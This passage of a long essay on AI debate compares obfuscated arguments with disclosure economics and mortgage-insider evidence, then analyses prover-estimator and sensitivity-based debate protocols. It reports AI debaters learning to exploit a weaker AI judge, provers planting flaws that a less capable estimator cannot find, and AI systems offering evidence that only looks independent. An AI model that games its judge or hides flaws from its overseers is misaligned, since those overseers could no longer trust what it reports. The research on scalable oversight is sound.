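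The laboratory result has the opposite weakness. The experiment was controlled, but its design guaranteed that every truth could be stated simply. The result shows that people trust complexity too much when they would lose nothing by distrusting it.

### AI buyers in a market with complicated fees

If people err because they are bad at arithmetic or overconfident, an AI system with a calculator might do better. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* tested AI buyers in an invented subscription market with two sellers. Each seller chose a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units of money and one of three ways to describe its fees. The plainest description stated the rules directly, another reordered the clauses, and the most complex gave yearly amounts and prices per 100 units that the buyer had to convert. All three described the same payment.

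To find what an offer costs, the buyer has to combine several terms. Suppose a 12-month contract has a setup fee of 10, a monthly charge of 20 plus a markup of 4, and a price of 0.50 for each unit above an allowance of 40. Customers who use at least 50 units get a monthly credit of 3. A customer who uses 60 units a month will pay

10 + 12 × (20 + 4 + 0.50 × 20 − 3) = 382.

Without the markup, she would pay 334. In the complicated version, the seller would quote 288 a year instead of 24 a month, and 50 per 100 extra units instead of 0.50 each.

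The AI buyer could take either offer or neither. With a calculator, it chose the best available option 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a buyer that instead received the correct total payment for each offer. The calculator also left the buyer better off on a fixed set of offers in which every combination of markup and description counted equally.

The order reversed when the sellers could respond. The study worked out which combinations of prices and descriptions each seller would stick to, given how the buyer chose, and took the one worst for consumers. Consumers gained at least 53 units per purchase decision when the buyer saw verified totals, and at least 33 when it had a calculator.

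A more accurate buyer can do worse because sellers choose which offers it sees. Suppose a buyer never makes a mistake when markups are low or medium and errs 30 percent of the time when they are high. On a test with equal numbers of all three, it errs 10 percent of the time. If sellers discover that high markups are the most profitable against this buyer, they will use only those, and its error rate will rise to 30 percent. It will also pay a high markup when it picks the better offer, because both offers will have one.

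This explanation fits the results, but the study doesn't prove it, and the size of the reversal is uncertain. When the sellers' strategies were chosen on 32 invented scenarios and tested on 16 others, verified totals kept an advantage of about 26 units (range roughly 11 to 42). When the study recomputed the strategies for many random reshufflings of the scenarios, the advantage ranged from −13 to 34, so it may not exist. The totals were also free and always correct, whereas a real market would have to pay somebody to make sure they were correct.

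The same effect is possible in debate. Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of debates, but debaters in training will learn to make the arguments she misjudges. If those include obfuscated arguments, her accuracy on the original set will overstate how well she judges the trained debaters. In a related case from 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. The debaters became more accurate on mathematics problems but also learned to exploit the judge.

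### Human and AI judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who begin with a wrong belief. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. A judge who thinks such aircraft never flew is likely to choose the second answer. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with the right general belief and half with the wrong one.

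Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, over three turns of at most 100 words each. Human judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Judges who instead heard a single consultant argue for one of the answers went from 51 to 49 percent, which is no real change.

Debate therefore helped, but judges were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The debate group also started from a lower level, which may explain part of the gain. When the researchers asked judges about a different statement on the same topic, accuracy rose from 51 to 58 percent, but the rise was too small to rule out chance.

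When the judges were AI models, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85 to 79 percent, although the drop could be due to chance. The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate. When all the judges on a panel were the same model, those in the minority switched from the right answer to the wrong one more often than from wrong to right. On panels that combined different models, they switched from wrong to right more often.

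In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied tasks whose answers a computer can check: 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. Unlike an opponent in a zero-sum debate, the critic may agree, so it doesn't have to attack sound work.

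They compared this with consultancy, in which only the proposer speaks, for five pairs of stronger and weaker models. They scored the judge by averaging how well it identified correct answers and how well it identified incorrect ones. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs, though one of these gains was only 7 points with simpler instructions. It made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy and rejected right ones about as often.

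Two conditions held in the three successful pairs but not in the others. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the pairs that did not benefit, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize its disagreement as if it were a witness's opinion. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues regard these conditions as a hypothesis. They also found that later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, because nearly all of it came from the critic's opening statement.

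### Whether anyone could have found the flaws

None of the 2026 debates appears to have contained an obfuscated argument, and the physics trees only partly qualify. The last column of the table shows what it would have taken to find the flaw.

| Debates | Where the flaw came from | What finding it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Physics problems, Barnes and Christiano | The proposer chose subclaims without knowing which were false | Reading every node of the tree |
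| Science and technology, Carro and colleagues | The researchers assigned one side a false statement | Checking about 300 words of argument |
| Programs and puzzles, Elasky and colleagues | The proposer made a mistake in its answer | Testing the answer, or a more capable critic |

In the physics debates, neither debater could say where the argument failed. But an argument tree with a few dozen or even a few hundred nodes is small enough for a patient person to read. These small-scale models of the problem show that people can build such arguments in ordinary language, but not that finding the flaw would be computationally intractable.

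Carro and colleagues' debates were far too short for that. A debater told to defend a false statement about supersonic aircraft may mislead the judge, but its opponent can read every sentence and dispute any of them. Judges who decided wrongly had been persuaded by a short argument. This is a different failure and probably calls for different remedies, such as combining the weighted votes of several judges, which raised the human judges' accuracy from 46 to 65 percent.

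The wrong answers in the programming problems are closer to obfuscated arguments in one respect, because the proposer was trying to solve the problem and failed without detecting its mistake. Where the critic was no better than the judge, everyone in the debate missed some of these mistakes. But they missed them because they lacked skill, and the researchers could identify every wrong answer by checking it against test cases or the correct solution.

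In these tasks, a critic could often be useful without locating the flaw. It could give an input for which the program returned the wrong output, and the judge could then reject the program without knowing which line was faulty. For a logic puzzle, it could show that the proposed rule failed on one of the examples. The primality test gave the opponent the same advantage in the factoring debate.

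## Products nobody has tested: sellers who do not know either

In the programming experiment, the proposer often didn't know that its program was wrong. Sellers may not know about defects in their products either. A couple selling their house may not know whether the drains are sound. American rules require mattress makers to test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic, so a maker may never find out. Economists have modeled such sellers since at least 1985, and these sellers have more in common with a debater than the bank that rigs its own securities does.

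### When silence stops being bad news

Unravelling requires buyers to be sure that the seller knows the quality of its product. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Dye asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. A manager has an obvious reason to keep a secret formula from competitors, but no such reason to withhold a forecast. In Dye's model, a manager may have no forecast, and investors can't tell that manager from one hiding a bad forecast.

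The earlier example, in which quality runs from 1 to 5 and buyers pay $100 a point, can show the effect. Suppose that half of the sellers don't know their own quality. They have nothing to disclose, and their products average 3. If the sellers who know they have a 1 or a 2 also keep quiet, then of every 100 sellers 50 are silent because they don't know and 20 are silent because they do. On average, a silent seller's product has a quality of

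(50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5) / 70 ≈ 2.57,

so buyers pay about $257 for it. A seller with a 2 would get only $200 by proving it and stays silent. A seller with a 3 still does better to disclose. No silent seller can improve on $257 by speaking, so unravelling stops there.

In Jin and colleagues' first experiment, senders with low numbers gained from silence because receivers guessed too high. Dye's investors don't make this mistake. In the example, buyers pay exactly what silent sellers' products are worth on average, and the sellers who honestly don't know bear the cost because they get $257 for products that average $300. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe the sellers with bad news as riding on the coattails of the ignorant ones.

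Ignorant sellers would like to prove their ignorance. This is hard because a seller can show a buyer a test report, but can't show her that none exists. Polinsky and Shavell therefore assume that no private auditor could certify a seller's ignorance.

The share of ignorant sellers affects which informed sellers stay silent. In the example, a seller with a 2 keeps quiet only if at least one seller in six is ignorant. If one in ten is, the only informed sellers who stay silent are those with a 1, and buyers pay silent sellers about $171.

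### An opponent who cannot find the flaw

In a debate, the counterpart of the silent seller is the opponent who says, "I cannot find the flaw." Under a zero-sum score, this opponent would win by naming a false step, so it has no reason to hide one, and if it names none, it doesn't know of one. The judge only has to estimate how often an opponent misses a flaw that is there.

Suppose 50 of every 100 arguments are sound, and the opponent finds the false step in 45 of the other 50. Of the 55 arguments that remain, 50 are sound, so the judge can be 91 percent confident in any one of them. If the opponent finds the false step in only five, 95 arguments remain and her confidence is 53 percent, hardly more than the 50 percent she had before the debate. She can count the false steps that opponents find but not the ones they miss, so she may not know which case she is in.

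The opponent may add that it knows the claim is false, but a dishonest opponent can say the same, and the judge can't tell them apart. The honest opponent is then in the position of Dye's ignorant manager, who can't be distinguished from a manager pretending to be ignorant. It is better placed only when it can show how it knows, as with the primality test.

### A free test that nobody runs

Dye's managers cannot choose whether they are informed, but many sellers can choose whether to test their products. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied such sellers and reached a result they call paradoxical. A seller fails to test and disclose only when the law requires sellers to disclose what they know.

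Suppose a product already on the shelf is worth either $0 or $100 to buyers, with equal odds. The seller can find out which by running a free test in private, and can prove a good result.

Suppose first that no law requires disclosure and that buyers expect nobody to test, so they pay $50 for a product without a test result. A seller who secretly tests gets $100 if the result is good, and can hide a bad result and still get $50. That averages $75, so every seller will want to test. Buyers can work this out too, so they come to treat a missing result as a bad one and pay nothing. Even a seller who would rather not test then has to.

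Now suppose the law requires sellers to disclose any result they have, and courts always enforce it. Buyers then know that a seller who discloses nothing hasn't tested, so they pay $50. Testing would bring $100 half the time and nothing the other half, which also averages $50. Sellers have no reason to test because they can't keep quiet about a bad result. If the test costs even a dollar, no seller will run it.

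| | No disclosure law | Sellers must disclose known results |
|---|---|---|
| Price with a good result | $100 | $100 |
| Price with a bad result | $0 | $0 |
| Price without a test | $0 | $50 |
| Average for a seller who tests | $50 | $50 |

American house sales are somewhat like the right-hand column. According to the legal publisher Nolo, most states require sellers to disclose problems with the house in writing, but usually only problems they personally know about, and sellers don't usually have to hire inspectors. An owner who suspects that the roof is rotting therefore has a reason not to check, though the buyer can hire her own inspector.

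A disclosure law also depends on someone finding out what the seller knew. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least sometimes, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. If courts uncover a hidden bad result one time in four, and hiding it brings in $50, only a fine above $200 deters the seller from hiding it. Sellers facing a smaller fine test and hide the bad results, while those facing a larger one have no reason to test, because a seller who never tested can't have hidden a result.

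### When a test is worth its cost

Society doesn't always lose when nobody has tested a product. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is being sold. The free test above gives foreknowledge, because the product already exists and the result changes only its price. If the test cost $10, sellers in a market without a disclosure law would all run it and average $40 after paying for it, instead of $50, and nobody would make better use of any product.

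If testing costs $30, there are two stable outcomes without a law. If nobody tests, a seller who secretly tests gains $25 on average, which isn't worth $30. If everybody tests, a seller without a result gets nothing, so testing gains each seller $50 and they all keep testing. Sellers are better off when nobody tests. *Exposure to the unexpected* has a more general result of this kind for contracts in which one party gathers information. When several outcomes are possible, that party always does best in the one where it gathers least.

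A test has more value if the seller can act on the result. Suppose the seller hasn't made the product yet, and making it costs $20. Half the time, a test would show that the product will be bad and save the seller that $20, so the test is worth $10. With a disclosure law, a seller who tests first earns $80 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $40. A seller who doesn't test earns $50 − $20 = $30. Testing raises the seller's earnings by $10, so the seller will test when the test is worth its cost and not otherwise. Without the law, testing raises earnings by at least $25, because the seller can also make the bad product and sell it without disclosing the result. The seller will then pay up to $25 for a test worth $10.

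The example is consistent with Shavell's main conclusions that voluntary disclosure gives too strong an incentive to gather information and that sellers should be required to disclose what they know. He concludes that buyers, however, may need the freedom to keep silent. Suppose a mining company thinks there may be ore under a farm. If, before making an offer, it had to show the farmer a survey that found ore, he would raise his price, so the company might not pay for a survey.

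The example assumes that the seller collects everything its product is worth. A firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model can't, because its customers value the product differently and it charges them all one price. When demand is a straight line, a firm that must disclose gains half of what society gains from knowing the risk, so it investigates too little. Letting firms hide bad results leads more of them to investigate, which brings more good news to consumers, but some consumers then buy products they would have refused if they had known the risk. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that decides between them.

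Shavell's conclusion about sellers also depends on the two sides starting out equally informed. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that owners often know more than buyers about their property even before investigating it. Mandatory disclosure then no longer gives the best outcome, and under some conditions Bar-Gill and Porat favor the voluntary rule. An owner's choice not to investigate can also reveal a suspicion. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have different hunches about their own products, consumers should expect more harm than average from a firm that has chosen not to find out.

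Sellers who do test may pick a test that tells buyers little. *Test Design* finds that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate markets where sellers choose what information to provide, and that a higher pass mark would leave buyers better informed.

### What mortgage insiders knew

The rigged-securities model depends on a bank that knows which of its loans are bad. The evidence is mixed on whether the people who sold mortgage securities before the 2008 crash knew what they were selling.

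Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at how these people bought and sold their own homes. A trader might earn a bonus for selling a security he distrusts, but not for losing money on his home. If he had expected house prices to collapse, he would have sold, or at least not bought another.

The researchers started from the list of 1,760 people who had registered for the mortgage and securities industry's largest conference in early 2006. They searched public records for 613 of them to find 400 mid-level employees who worked with mortgage securities, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, and deliberately took more names from the firms most prominent in the crisis. For comparison, they traced 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law, matched to the first group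 by age and place of work. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and also earned well during the boom. The researchers then used property records to find each person's purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010, which involved 604 to 674 properties per group.

Over those years house prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled, reaching their peak in 2006, and then fell by more than 30 percent. Cheng and colleagues looked for four signs that the mortgage staff saw the fall coming: selling homes in 2004–2006, avoiding buying second or more expensive homes in those years, doing better overall on their property than the other groups, and buying homes that were modest for their incomes.

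They found little evidence of any of them. The mortgage staff increased their exposure to housing during the boom, mainly by buying second homes and trading up, and they did so more in Southern California, where the boom was bigger, than around New York. Their property did significantly worse than that of the comparison groups, and staff on the side that issued and sold the securities did particularly badly. In 2007–2009 they also sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last. The income figures come from mortgage applications and are noisy, so the fourth test is weaker than the others.

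The study doesn't cover a person's whole finances, so some of the staff may have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show. Cheng and colleagues doubt this explains much, because betting against house prices was difficult and expensive at the time. The more important limit is that these were well-paid people buying homes for themselves, so their purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of loans to borrowers with poor credit.

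Other evidence suggests that insiders did know about those loans. The official American inquiry into the crisis reported that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". In e-mails disclosed through lawsuits, people who put mortgage securities together called them garbage. Many studies also find that lenders screened borrowers less carefully when they planned to sell the loans. But in August 2007, an executive at the insurer AIG told investors that he couldn't imagine a realistic case in which the company would lose a dollar on its mortgage securities, though he had a strong incentive to reassure them.

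Both bodies of evidence can be right because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A banker can know that a particular security is full of bad loans without expecting house prices to fall across the country. Cheng and colleagues accept that selling loans on may have made lenders careless. They conclude only that the average person in their sample did not expect this to cause trouble in the wider housing market. If so, insiders could identify bad securities but did not see the danger to the market as a whole. This is the reverse of an obfuscated debate, where a debater knows that the argument is wrong but can't find the flawed step.

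The study of home purchases counts against the simpler story that Wall Street as a whole foresaw the crash and sold the risk to outsiders. It doesn't refute the rigged-securities model, which assumes only that sellers know about the parts of a security.

It is less clear why the mortgage staff missed the bubble. In an early draft from April 2012, Cheng and colleagues reported that real estate lawyers, who knew the market but worked outside the securities business, did better on their own homes than the mortgage staff. That would suggest a careful observer could have seen something, but the draft was preliminary, and in the published study they allow that even a person who used all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble.

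Several theories treat the ignorance as partly the industry's own doing. In one, wishful thinking spreads among colleagues until nobody wants to look. In another, the industry may have designed its supposedly riskless debt so that nobody had much reason to investigate the risk, because such debt is easier to trade when neither side asks questions. The home purchases fit these theories, but they also fit an ordinary mistake.

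### Ignorance a debater can choose

Suppose designers could tell whether a debater believes each of its statements, and deducted a point for each one it knows to be false. Because this rule would punish only known falsehoods, it would have the same weakness in debate as the disclosure law has in the market.

Suppose a proposer with a false answer can choose between two arguments for it. It can check every step of the first, so it knows which one is false, and an equally capable opponent finds that step nine times in ten. In the second, the false step is among steps that neither debater can check. Suppose also that winning earns 1 point, and that the judge accepts half of the arguments in which nobody names a flaw and rejects all the others. Without the deduction, the first argument earns 0.05 points on average and the second earns 0.5. The deduction takes 1 point from the first, leaving −0.95,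 and nothing from the second, because the proposer doesn't know which of its steps is false. The rule therefore strengthens the proposer's existing preference for the argument it can't check.

The same rule could discourage an honest proposer from checking its work. It can assert a doubtful step in good faith if it hasn't checked it, but if it checks and finds the step false, it has to find another argument or lose the point. Whether it checks anyway depends on what it gains. A seller gains from testing because buyers pay more for a proven result. A judge who can't follow the argument can't tell whether the proposer checked it, so the honest proposer may gain less.

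Designers could instead apply the deduction to the conclusion. A proposer in the RSA-2048 debate could then avoid the penalty by not running the primality test, staying ignorant by choice much like the homeowner. Since the test takes less than a second, the designers could run it for both debaters.

Nobody can identify the false subclaim, because nobody can find a factor of the number. The sellers in Matthews and Postlewaite's paper can always test, and the disclosure rule only affects whether they want to. If no seller in the example could test, every product would sell for $50 with or without the rule, and buyers would have no reason to hold a missing result against anyone. In such a case, penalizing a debater for not knowing which step is false would be like fining a seller for skipping a test that doesn't exist. It would also penalize an honest debater that relies on a rule of thumb it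 can't document.

A debater who can't check its argument may still have chosen that argument over one it could check. The proposer who dated the letter before 1650 did this by passing over subclaims that an archive could settle.

If the judge knew that the proposer had avoided a checkable argument, she could reason as buyers do about a firm that chose not to investigate its own product. But she usually sees only the argument the proposer made. The opponent can sometimes help, for example by pointing out that the archive holds dated samples of the watermark and asking why the proposer doesn't rely on them. If the proposer's answer is true, the samples should support it, so a proposer who still avoids them looks like the owner who won't climb to the roof.

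This only works if the question has a checkable answer somewhere. The physicist with the right answer to the iceberg problem may have no short argument that a layperson could check, and her opponent may not have one either. Both then offer arguments that the judge can't check, one by choice and the other by necessity, and the judge has no archive to send them to.

Polinsky and Shavell also consider strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product does, whatever it knew and however careful it was. Consumers then don't need to know the risk, because the firm will compensate them, so it makes no difference whether the law requires disclosure. A firm still gains by learning the risk, since it has to pay for the harm. The equivalent in debate would be the penalty for false conclusions discussed earlier alongside warranties. That penalty works only if the truth comes out in time.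 Some newer protocols instead reject any argument that nobody can check, whether or not the proposer had a better one.

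## Two debate protocols that rule against arguments nobody can check

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the mathematical theory of debate, proposes a test for a proposer whose argument nobody can check. The opponent asks the proposer to solve problems of the same kind to which the opponent already knows the answers. Similarly, a collector who doubts that a dealer can recognize forgeries can show him a painting she knows is forged.

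In the RSA-2048 argument, the proposer claims that certain ranges contain no prime factor, which it can't verify. The opponent multiplies two large primes and gives the product to a copy of the proposer that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy wrongly claims that a range contains no factor, the opponent names the prime in that range and wins. If the copy answers that it can't tell, the opponent can use that answer against the original, which claimed to be able to tell for RSA-2048.

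The opponent must be able to make such problems, and the proposer must be unable to tell them from real ones. The post gives an example where the first condition fails. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string that nobody can predict without computing it. Suppose the problem is to find a number that, when appended to a given text, makes the hash function output a string starting with many zeros. The opponent can't prepare a solved example, because finding such a number is the hard part. If the problem allows any target string, the opponent can choose the number first, compute the string and use it as the target.

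A reader also objected that the copy could say "I don't know" when it sees an unfamiliar number. The reply conceded that such an answer counts against the proposer only if the two problems are about equally hard. Nobody knew how to state that condition usefully, so the protocol did not yet work.

Two later protocols set their rules and payoffs so that the proposer doesn't benefit from offering an argument in which neither debater could find a flaw, rather than testing what the proposer knows.

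### Betting on probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the first of the two protocols, prover-estimator debate, in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. The proposer is called the prover and the opponent the estimator. The estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, whereas the opponent in older protocols had to choose which one to attack.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The prover earns a small prize if a random draw from that probability agrees with its answer.
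2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A trusted random process uses them to draw "true" or "false" for each one, and an agreed rule combines the draws into a result for the claim.
4. The prover gains or loses the gap between that result and the estimator's earlier probability, depending on whether it called the direction correctly.
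5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim as the new claim. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the random draw.

If the estimator says 30 percent and the prover says that is too low, the prover gains 0.7 points when the result is "true" and loses 0.3 when it is "false". Both amounts are multiplied by the stake for that round. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise from round to round.

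Suppose a prover defends a false claim with 100 subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives the claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a 99 percent probability of being true, because each is equally likely to be the false one.

Every random draw now contains one false subclaim, so the claim comes out false, as the estimator predicted, and the prover wins nothing. The estimator has to specify this dependence between the subclaims. If it had treated the 100 subclaims as independent, all of them would have come out true 37 percent of the time, and the prover could have won the difference by arguing that the opening probability was too low.

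The prover must then pick a subclaim and bet on it. If it bets that 99 percent is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero. The opposite bet also averages zero. The prover can split the chosen subclaim into 100 more, but then each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the false one. It can't profit from the estimator's inability to find the flaw because it can't find the flaw either.

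### When the estimator gains by lying

The estimator could also lie by giving a true claim a probability of zero, which the rising stakes are meant to prevent. With one round of splitting and stakes that rise fourfold at each step, the opening prize is worth 1/16 of a point, the consistency check up to 1/4 and the judge's ruling up to 1.

Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. To pretend that the claim is false, the estimator has to say that at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so its estimate for at least one of them must be too low by about a quarter. The prover challenges that estimate as too low and wins about 0.26 points when the judge confirms that the paper supports the claim. The estimator saves 0.06 points by denying the prover its prize but loses about four times as much on the challenge, so it does better to tell the truth.

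If the true claim instead rests on 1,000 steps that must all hold, the estimator does better by lying. It says that the claim is false and that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the false one, so the prover can expose an error of only 0.001 in any one step.

The table shows what the prover earns on average when the estimator plays as well as it can.

| Claim and argument | Estimator's best reply | Prover's payoff |
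|---|---|---|
| True; 66 of 99 papers support it | The claim is true | 0.063 |
| True; 1,000 steps must all hold | The claim is false, and any step could be the false one | 0.001 |
| False; one step of 1,000 is false and nobody knows which | The same | 0 |
| False; only the prover knows which step is false | The claim is false, and each step is 50 percent likely to be true | 0.5 |

The second and third rows are nearly identical, so the protocol hardly distinguishes an honest but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, and it gives almost no reward for either.

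In the last row, the prover picks its own false step, says that the estimator rated it too highly, and scores for exposing a flaw it planted. With at least one false step in every draw, the estimator can hold the prover to half a point by rating every step at 50 percent. If it assumed that nobody knew where the flaw was and rated each step at 99.9 percent, it would lose 0.999 points. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the protocol in plainer terms, and a reader asked about this kind of flaw in the comments. Irving replied that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. If the two are similar models and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or context, he doesn't expect the prover to be able to hide a flaw from it. If the prover is a much stronger or very different model, he expects arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

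The protocol therefore works against flaws whose location nobody knows, but it needs a separate safeguard against flaws planted on purpose. A bank that had rigged its mortgage pools would defeat the protocol unless buyers could consult the bank's staff about every loan.

### Stability and the 2026 correction

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can cause only a limited error in the probability of its conclusion. They compare this to a check researchers often make when combining many scientific studies, dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. For a change to a computer program, the prover would need enough tests to show that the program probably works even if the estimator doubts every test a little.

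The 2025 version required errors to shrink at each level of the argument. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, pointed out that this excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. The corrected proofs allow errors to grow but limit how fast they grow.

Error growth is hard to avoid, as a small example shows. Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three witnesses are right, and all three are. The estimator gives each witness a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it treats their errors as independent, two or more are wrong only 2.8 percent of the time, so the error shrinks. But it can also assign a 5 percent chance to each of the three pairs being wrong together, with no other errors possible. Each witness still has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, but the claim now fails 15 percent of the time. A prover who looks only at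 the overall probability of each subclaim, as in the corrected proof, can't tell these cases apart.

In this example the error can grow by a factor of 1.5. The factor is nearly 4 for the claim that 66 of 99 papers support, and 1,000 for the argument with 1,000 necessary steps. The stakes must rise by at least this factor each round, so the opening prize shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With a factor of 4 and three levels of splitting, the opening prize is 1/256 of a point.

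That matters for training, because a small difference between honest and dishonest payoffs takes many debates to detect. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of debates needed grows like the factor raised to the power of the number of levels, which comes to 64 here. If an opponent picked one of 99 subclaims at random at each of the three levels, it would take about 970,000 debates on average to find one false subclaim.

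The corrected paper proves two main guarantees:

- A prover earns at least the opening prize, whatever the estimator does, if it answers correctly, has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to roughly the prize multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. This is true even if the arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

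A lack of stability therefore makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let false answers win. Suppose the prover lacks a stable argument for 1 percent of questions and can't answer all the subclaims for another 1 percent. Once training is close enough to equilibrium, the detailed proof limits wrong answers to 5 percent of questions, compared with 4 percent in the main text's version of the theorem.

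It is less clear where stable arguments come from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a claim has a stable argument if enough independent pieces of evidence support it. Their proof uses a majority-voting method that goes back to John von Neumann. If three sources are each right 80 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If two of them copied the third, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time.

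The protocol doesn't check whether pieces of evidence are independent, but designers who rely on majority voting for stability need that independence for safety too. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that an AI system could supply many pieces of evidence that only look independent. It also says most real arguments have at least one unstable point. For instance, a debater may begin by restating the question more precisely, and if it gets that wrong, later evidence doesn't help.

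### What the estimator has to compute

The estimator needs probabilities that the prover can't beat, but it doesn't need to find the false step. The proof builds these probabilities in rounds, starting with every combination of answers equally likely. Each round finds a bet that the prover could make profitably, on average over all the questions it might face, and adjusts the probabilities to remove that profit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this ends after a limited number of adjustments, so a fairly small calculation that uses the prover's abilities can reproduce the final probabilities.

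But nobody can run this procedure, because every adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, and training would have to find it. AISI thinks such a proof probably can't avoid some exponentially long calculation, and has asked researchers to confirm or refute this.

The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. In the detailed proof, the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a split, which makes a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. For the 99 papers, the factor would have 90 digits, so designers would have to split each claim into only a few subclaims at a time. The work also grows fourfold each time they halve the profit they let the prover make.

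The estimator's probabilities depend on how the prover plays, so the guarantee applies to a game in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against an estimator that has adapted to its current strategy.

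In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first attempt to train models this way. They used small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and questions about long reading passages. Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's average payoff was usually negative. In a sample debate from the middle-sized model, the subclaims were only loosely related to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent even though it had the passage.

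Guan and Hou blame their results on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and say this isn't only a matter of scale. That is hard to judge because, as they acknowledge, the models were small, the arguments were shallow, and another AI model, standing in for the judge, gave noisy rulings. They also trained the estimator to match that model's rulings rather than to win the game, so the two debaters' payoffs were not opposed as the theory requires. They did not measure obfuscation, and they don't regard the results as a refutation.

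Barnes praised the mathematics but doubts that it changes much about obfuscated arguments. She thinks the problem was always to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and that a judge could already avoid false conclusions by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She hopes that honest debaters can usually find a stable argument for whatever they know, and thinks those in her trials may have used the wrong tactics. But she also mentions a counterexample, in which a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated texts may translate correctly but have no evidence to show a judge.

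### Rejecting fragile arguments at the outset

Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen published the second protocol in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The protocol uses the same idea of stability but does not require the opponent to give probabilities.

The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit set in advance, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim, until the judge rules on a statement small enough to check.

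Sensitivity here equals the factor by which errors can grow in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate. It is easy to calculate for a majority vote, and the table compares the earlier example of 66 supporting papers out of 99 with other majorities.

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest errors if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
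| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The sensitivity is 1 divided by the chance of finding an error. The paper rounds the third case to a 1 in 4 chance and a sensitivity of 4. If the limit is 4, a proposer that relies on 50 or 55 papers loses without any check, even if it reported every paper correctly.

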